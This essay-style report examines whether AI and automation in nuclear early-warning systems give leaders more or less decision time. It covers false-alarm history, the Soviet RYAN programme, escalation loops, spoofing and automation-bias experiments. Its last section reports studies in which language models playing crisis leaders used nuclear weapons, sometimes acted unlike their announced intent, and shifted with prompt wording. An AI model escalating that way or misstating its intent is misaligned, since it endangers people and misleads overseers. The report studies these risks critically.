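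The most useful data for narrowing the disagreement over safeguards and luck would be a complete log of American and Russian alarms since 1980, including how long each lasted, how far up the chain of command it went and what evidence exposed it. The case for safeguards would be strong if officers nearly always had two or more independent reasons to reject an alarm, with several minutes to spare. If many alarms ended only because a particular person was on duty or a particular radar was working, luck would be the better explanation. Investigators could also compare similar alarms in calm and tense periods to see whether people believed them more quickly when tensions were high, and count how often one fault affected several checks.

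Governments keep most of this information secret, and even a complete log would leave some doubt about the rarest failures. If convincing false alarms occurred at the rate in the example, one in 10,000 per day, the chance of having none in 50 years would be about one in six. Fifty years without a mistaken launch could therefore mean that a system is very safe, or that it produces a convincing false alarm every few decades on average.

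## Whether automation gives leaders more time or less

Officers recognized most of the known false alarms within minutes, so a few extra minutes could determine whether a leader acts on the next one. Automation could provide that time by speeding up the steps before and after the leader's decision. But the time saved could be useless if a faster system encourages planners to set an earlier deadline or turns the leader's approval into a formality.

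Conventional war offers one precedent. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Lauren Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that 20 people in an American army corps, using an AI targeting tool called the Maven Smart System, matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. In the 2026 war against Iran, Maven reportedly got information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, and US forces attacked thousands of targets in a short time. They seem to have used much of the saved time for more strikes. A nuclear warning is different because the missiles' flight time sets the deadline, so any minutes saved could give the president more time to decide, but only if the launch plan reserves them for that.

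### From a short deadline to advance authority

A government could move from a short deadline to automatic retaliation in five steps, each of which would look reasonable at the time.

| Step | What pushes a government to take it | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Warning time shrinks | Opponents move missiles closer or build ones that sensors detect late | Limits on where missiles can be based, or forces that can survive an attack |
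| Machines filter the data | Sensors produce more readings than officers can check in a few minutes | A separate display of unfiltered data, and officers who practice reading it |
| Machines rank the options | The president's briefing lasts about a minute | A rule that software may list options, including waiting, but not rank them |
| A person only approves | Checking the advice takes longer than the time left, and the machine has usually been right | A minimum time for the decision, with no launch if it runs out |
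| Leaders grant authority in advance | They fear decapitation, and approval already looks like a formality | Successors and command links that survive an attack, or a law requiring a human order |

Each step toward automation makes the next one easier. Software that assesses an attack already has the data needed to compare responses, so planners will want it to rank those responses too. A leader who receives the ranking with three minutes left can accept or reject it but can hardly work out an alternative. If leaders then approve the top choice in every exercise, a planner can argue that requiring their approval slows the response without adding any judgment.

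Still, a government can stop at any point. The United States has used computers to process warning data for decades without letting them launch anything, and the Soviet leadership never adopted the fully automatic system that some officials wanted. The last step is also much larger than the others, because until then a person can still refuse to launch. The best place to intervene is probably the first step, since a country that can safely wait a day before retaliating gains little from automation that saves three minutes.

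### Minutes that software could return

In Blair's timeline, people spend four minutes rating the warning and five more reaching the president and advisers. If software helped them cut these steps to two and three minutes, the president would have 11 minutes to decide instead of seven. But the extra four minutes would all come at the start, when only the infrared satellites have detected anything. Radars still could not detect a missile until it rose above their horizon.

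Faster steps after the decision would help more. The radars may not confirm the attack until minute 15, and the president has to decide by minute 17. If better communications let the war room and the launch crews handle the order in two minutes instead of four, the president could wait until minute 19 and would have twice as long to consider the radar evidence. But people would have less time to notice a mistaken order.

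Better discrimination, the ability to tell a real attack from something else, could save far more time than faster processing. If a program recognized falling debris or a research rocket within seconds, nobody would need to wake the president. A program could also search for information that people fail to pass on. In 1995, software that matched radar tracks against launch notices might have ended the alarm over Norway's research rocket almost at once. Some of these improvements do not require AI. In June 1980, a simple program could have compared the command posts' screens and flagged that they showed different numbers of missiles.

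The June 1980 alarm also shows that a correct finding may not be enough to end an alert. By one timeline, the alert went on for about half an hour after NORAD had reported that no sensor had detected an attack. Officers need permission to end an alert when the evidence is good, and evidence they can check. A report that no radar has detected anything and that the missile count keeps changing gives a president a reason to wait that doesn't depend on trusting a bare estimate, such as a 3 percent probability of attack.

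The countries under the most time pressure would benefit least from being better able to tell real attacks from false alarms. A country that depends on launching before impact could lose most of its force if it dismissed a real attack, so its officers will set the filter to let more doubtful warnings through.

### The Soviet search for earlier warning

In the early 1980s, the Soviet Union tried to gain time with new sensors and a program to detect preparations for an attack days in advance. The fullest American account is *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a top-secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, declassified in 2015. The board estimated that Soviet radars had given about 13 minutes' warning of American ICBMs. By 1983, new radars and satellites had raised this to about 30 minutes.

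Then NATO began deploying Pershing II missiles in West Germany. The Soviets calculated that these cut the warning of an attack on Moscow to about eight minutes, less than they had before they began adding new sensors. The missile could not actually reach Moscow, but Warsaw Pact sources put its range at 2,500 kilometers instead of 1,800.

The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, announced Project RYAN (from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack") to its senior officers in May 1981. Its agents were to look for signs that the West was preparing a surprise attack. The KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984) sorts these signs into political, military, intelligence, civil defense and economic categories. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, counts 292 of them in the files of the Stasi, East Germany's security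 ministry. Many concerned activity around government buildings in Washington, including the White House parking lot. Others, such as the mass slaughter of cattle, reflected how the Warsaw Pact itself might have prepared for war.

The KGB also put a computer model into service in 1979. According to the advisory board, the model compared Soviet and American power to identify situations in which Soviet weakness might tempt the United States to strike first. It was also meant to warn when the Soviet Union had fallen so far behind that a preemptive attack of its own might be justified. The board thought Soviet leaders were "highly dependent" on the model. Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program* quotes the board's description of a database of "over 40,000 weighted elements."

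The East German files suggest a less impressive system. Benjamin Fischer, a retired CIA officer, finds no sign in them that the KGB ranked the indicators or weighted them numerically, and he notes complaints about software and algorithms that engineers apparently never resolved. The two accounts may describe different parts of the effort, one a model of the overall balance of power and the other a checklist for spies. If so, it is unclear how many of the spies' reports were ever entered into the computer.

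The reporting system had a serious flaw with or without a computer. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, said agents had to report alarming information even if they did not believe it. Their reports alarmed headquarters, which asked for more. Because the agents all worked from the same list of signs, several could report the same one, and headquarters could mistake this for independent confirmation. Some of the people in charge recognized the danger. In August 1984 Lev Shapkin, a senior KGB officer, spoke to his East German counterpart of "the problem of not getting deceived."

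Historians disagree about how close the NATO exercise Able Archer came to causing a war. During the exercise, which rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in November 1983, the Soviet Union put air forces in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert. The advisory board concluded that Soviet fears were real and that the United States might unintentionally have put relations "on a hair trigger." American intelligence had judged in 1984 that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent war. Fischer thinks they were nervous but not terrified. In 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, privately told the East German security minister that Washington was preparing for war but not willing to start one.

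No public evidence shows that RYAN's model ever recommended an attack. The more likely harm is that it made false alarms easier to believe. Suppose RYAN had raised a leader's estimate of the chance of an attack on a given day from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000. If a convincing false alarm occurred once in 10,000 days, the leader would have judged a warning 91 percent likely to be real, rather than 9 percent. A program meant to give leaders days of extra warning could have made them more willing to act within minutes.

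### When two warning systems react to each other

If one country raises its alert level, the other country's sensors will detect the change, and its software may recommend a higher alert in response. The first country's software will then detect that response. Suppose a false reading raises country A's alert by one level and nobody corrects it. For each level that either country rises, the other rises by a fraction of a level, g, in response. Country A then settles at 1 ÷ (1 − g²) levels above normal, and country B at g times that.

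| How strongly each side reacts (g) | Country A's rise | Country B's rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 level | None |
| 0.5 | 1.3 levels | 0.7 levels |
| 0.9 | 5.3 levels | 4.7 levels |
| 1 or more | Keeps rising | Keeps rising |

Software can make an exchange between two sides dangerous by reacting faster than people, even if it reacts no more strongly. Ten responses take two and a half days if officials spend six hours on each, which gives somebody time to telephone the other side, but only ten minutes if software spends a minute on each.

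Better sensors would not reveal the mistake, because everything they detect after the first false reading is real, including the movement of Country B's bombers. Country A's software may count this movement as new evidence for the original warning, although B is only reacting to A.

During Able Archer, the American officers in charge saw signs of the Soviet alert and did nothing, so their g in this example would be zero. The advisory board thought they had acted correctly, but on instinct, because nobody had told them what the signs might mean. Designers could build some of this restraint into a system. Software could recommend a change of alert but leave the order to an officer, and a rule could require a pause between alert levels. Programmers could also mark evidence that might be a reaction to their own side's moves, so the software would give it less weight. All of these measures would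 slow the response to a real attack.

### Learning from attacks that have never happened

In the 18 months that Hart and Goldwater examined, American officers held 147 conferences about possible threats, and none was an attack. A program trained only on such records could be right every time by always outputting "no attack."

With no real attacks to learn from, the program has to train on simulated ones, and it may learn to recognize features of the simulation rather than of an attack. If the simulated data are cleaner than real data, for example, it may learn to treat clean data as a sign of attack. A real attack might also begin with jamming, cyberattacks and the loss of some sensors, which the program could mistake for an equipment failure. Simulations also reflect their designers' assumptions. RYAN's designers assumed that the West would prepare for war roughly as they would, and a modern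 simulation could contain the same mistake as an unstated assumption.

Experience accumulates too slowly to prove that such a program is safe. If a system makes no errors in n independent trials, statisticians can be 95 percent confident that its error rate is below about 3/n. Showing that it misjudges fewer than one possible threat in 1,000 would therefore take about 3,000 cases without an error, or 30 years at the rate Hart and Goldwater recorded. Human officers have no better record of judging real attacks, but they can sometimes explain why an alarm seems wrong even when nobody anticipated that kind of error.

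An enemy can also manipulate the data the system receives, which is called spoofing. It might insert false tracks into a data link, or make small changes to a signal that a person would ignore but that cause a machine-learning model to misclassify it. False information could also cause an alarm unintentionally. While the KGB was looking for signs of a surprise attack, American agencies were using double agents to pass it documents about US military programs. The FBI later noted that some of this material could have implied American plans for a preemptive attack.

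An attacker might also stage harmless activity for months, until the software learned to ignore it. A second type of sensor makes deception harder, but it helps less if one program interprets the data from both.

### How people treat a machine's advice

Operators can make mistakes by trusting a machine too much or too little. In 2003, failures in the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people. The operators' habit of relying on the automatic settings made the problem worse. In 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's computer system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification.

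In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn tested how people use AI advice in a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation, randomly right or wrong, from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

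People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for people with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. But the figures include changes from wrong answers to right ones, so they measure reliance on the AI rather than mistakes. People also changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in harder rounds. These rounds gave them less time but also hid more of the aircraft, so the effect of time pressure alone is unclear.

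In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Army's academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation 3.9 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the survey group. These are percentages of all such rounds, including those in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8 percent for the cadets and 18 percent for the survey group.

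The cadets also paid more attention than the public to whether the adviser had been well tested. They changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when told that it had been tested extensively and in 4.6 percent when told that testing was still under way. The public hardly distinguished between the two descriptions. This is encouraging because it suggests that military users can learn to trust a machine only as much as its testing justifies. The study does not prove that training made the difference, since the cadets were also better at identifying aircraft in the practice rounds and took the test three years later than the public, when AI was more familiar.

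Both groups reportedly rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of rounds. That figure probably exaggerates their distrust. The number of rounds in the analysis suggests that it included those in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. If so, participants who were already right and kept their answer were counted as rejecting the advice.

A president would be in a weaker position than the cadets, who could check the AI against a picture and a guide to the aircraft's features. Their AI was also wrong about half the time, which gave them reason to doubt it. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review that found more automation bias when a machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A warning system that had been right for 20 years would therefore be harder to question when it failed. The experiment also could not test whether people notice something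 the machine fails to report.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Researchers have also put language models, the text-generating software behind chatbots, in the role of leaders or their advisers. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play rival leaders in nuclear crises. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement.

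*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to choose from fixed lists of actions in 151 scenarios written by specialists. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested whether the language of a prompt affects the decision to launch. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) looked for simple ways to make a model less aggressive.

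| Study | Models tested | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash | 21 games, 329 turns |
| Jensen and colleagues | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, GLM-4.7, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-235B | About 380,000 answers |
| Touchent | GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, Gemini Pro 3.1 and Flash 3, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max, DeepSeek V3.2 | 30 runs for each model, scenario and language |
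| Elbaum and Panter | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 10 simulations for each setting |

Several of the companies have since released newer models, but no published crisis test seems to cover them, so the results may not describe the systems governments could buy today.

In Payne's simulation, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Rival models had learned to predict restraint and missed the change. No model chose even a minor concession in any game. The simulation also included random accidents, which replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one without telling the opponent. Two of the three all-out nuclear attacks occurred when an accident escalated a drastic step that GPT-5.2 had already chosen. Gemini chose the third.

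There were only 21 games, and the deadlines came with different scenarios, so something else in the scenarios may have caused part of the change. The deadline was also a turn number, so it did not give the model less time to think. The model was responding to a scenario in which it would lose if it did not act. A frightened president might respond the same way, but the games did not test how well software works at high speed.

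Press reports made the findings sound simpler than they were. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reported nuclear use in 95 percent of games. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gave the same figure for nuclear threats. Payne's paper says that both sides made nuclear signals in 95 percent of games, and that individual models used tactical weapons in 64 to 86 percent of their games. Both reports could be right, because a game involves nuclear use if either side fires, so the share of games with nuclear use can be higher than the rate for any one model.

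In the Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark, models chose to use nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 percent of answers about escalation. The share of answers that chose either nuclear threats or nuclear use ranged from 8 percent (ERNIE) to 23 percent (GLM). When the researchers asked the same question five times, all five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. For 24 percent, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models recommended nuclear options about three times as often when advising North Korea as when advising the United States, though some of that difference may reflect real strategy. The researchers had no human answers for comparison, so nobody knows whether experts would have been more consistent.

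Touchent told each model to win a game against an opponent that could not retaliate, and the instructions did not mention morality or civilians. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning, it launched in 40 percent of English runs and in none of the Japanese runs. In another test, telling it to reason in Japanese about an English prompt cut its launch rate from 93 to 37 percent. Five other models launched in most runs, whatever the language.

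Three of these studies tested GPT-5.2. It almost never chose nuclear use in the benchmark, but it used tactical weapons in 64 percent of Payne's games and launched in at least 93 percent of Touchent's runs. Its advice depends heavily on how somebody sets up the question, so it makes little sense to ask how aggressive the model is in general. In a real crisis, a junior officer in a hurry might set up the question.

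Elbaum and Panter see this sensitivity as an opportunity. In a simulated 14-day crisis among eight countries, they cut the model's average escalation score by 48 percent by reducing the randomness of its output. Asking the model to consider ways to de-escalate cut the score by 57 percent and eliminated nuclear actions. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. But they tested only one small model, and a lower score does not mean better advice. If fewer than 50 extra words can lower the score that much, other words could presumably raise it.

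These experiments bear on the later steps toward automation, where software might summarize intelligence or rank a president's options, and they give good reason not to rely on one answer from one model for those tasks. They do not measure how well a warning system works. A warning program has to determine from infrared and radar signals whether missiles are in flight, while a language model in a game produces a plausible next move from a written story in which the crisis is already real. How often the model launches is therefore no evidence of how often a sensor program would mistake glare for a missile.

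### Tests that would settle the question

The most useful experiment would put real warning officers, and former officials playing the president, through the same scenarios. Some groups would use the present system, some would add AI that filters the data, and some would add AI that also ranks the options. Half of each group would have seven minutes to decide and the other half 30. The scenarios would include real attacks, ordinary false alarms and spoofed data. Researchers would record how much time the leader had left after evidence from a second type of sensor arrived, how often false alarms led to a launch and how often people dismissed a real attack. They would need about 550 decisions under each condition to reliably distinguish an error rate of 8 percent from one of 4 percent, which would require many officers and short scenarios.

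Engineers could also test the software on recorded data from past alarms that were not used to develop it, and measure how many minutes it would have saved. A separate team should write the simulated attacks, so that the software could not succeed just because the attacks matched its designers' assumptions. Two teams could also independently build opposing warning systems, connect them in a simulation and introduce one false reading to see whether the alert levels settle or keep rising.

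Automation would have the benefits its supporters claim if crews using AI rejected more false alarms without missing more attacks, and if leaders still had more time when the data were spoofed. If the software helped when it filtered data but not when it also ranked the options, governments would have a good reason to use it only for filtering. They would also need to check the launch plan again a few years after introducing the software, to see whether the president still had the minutes it had saved.
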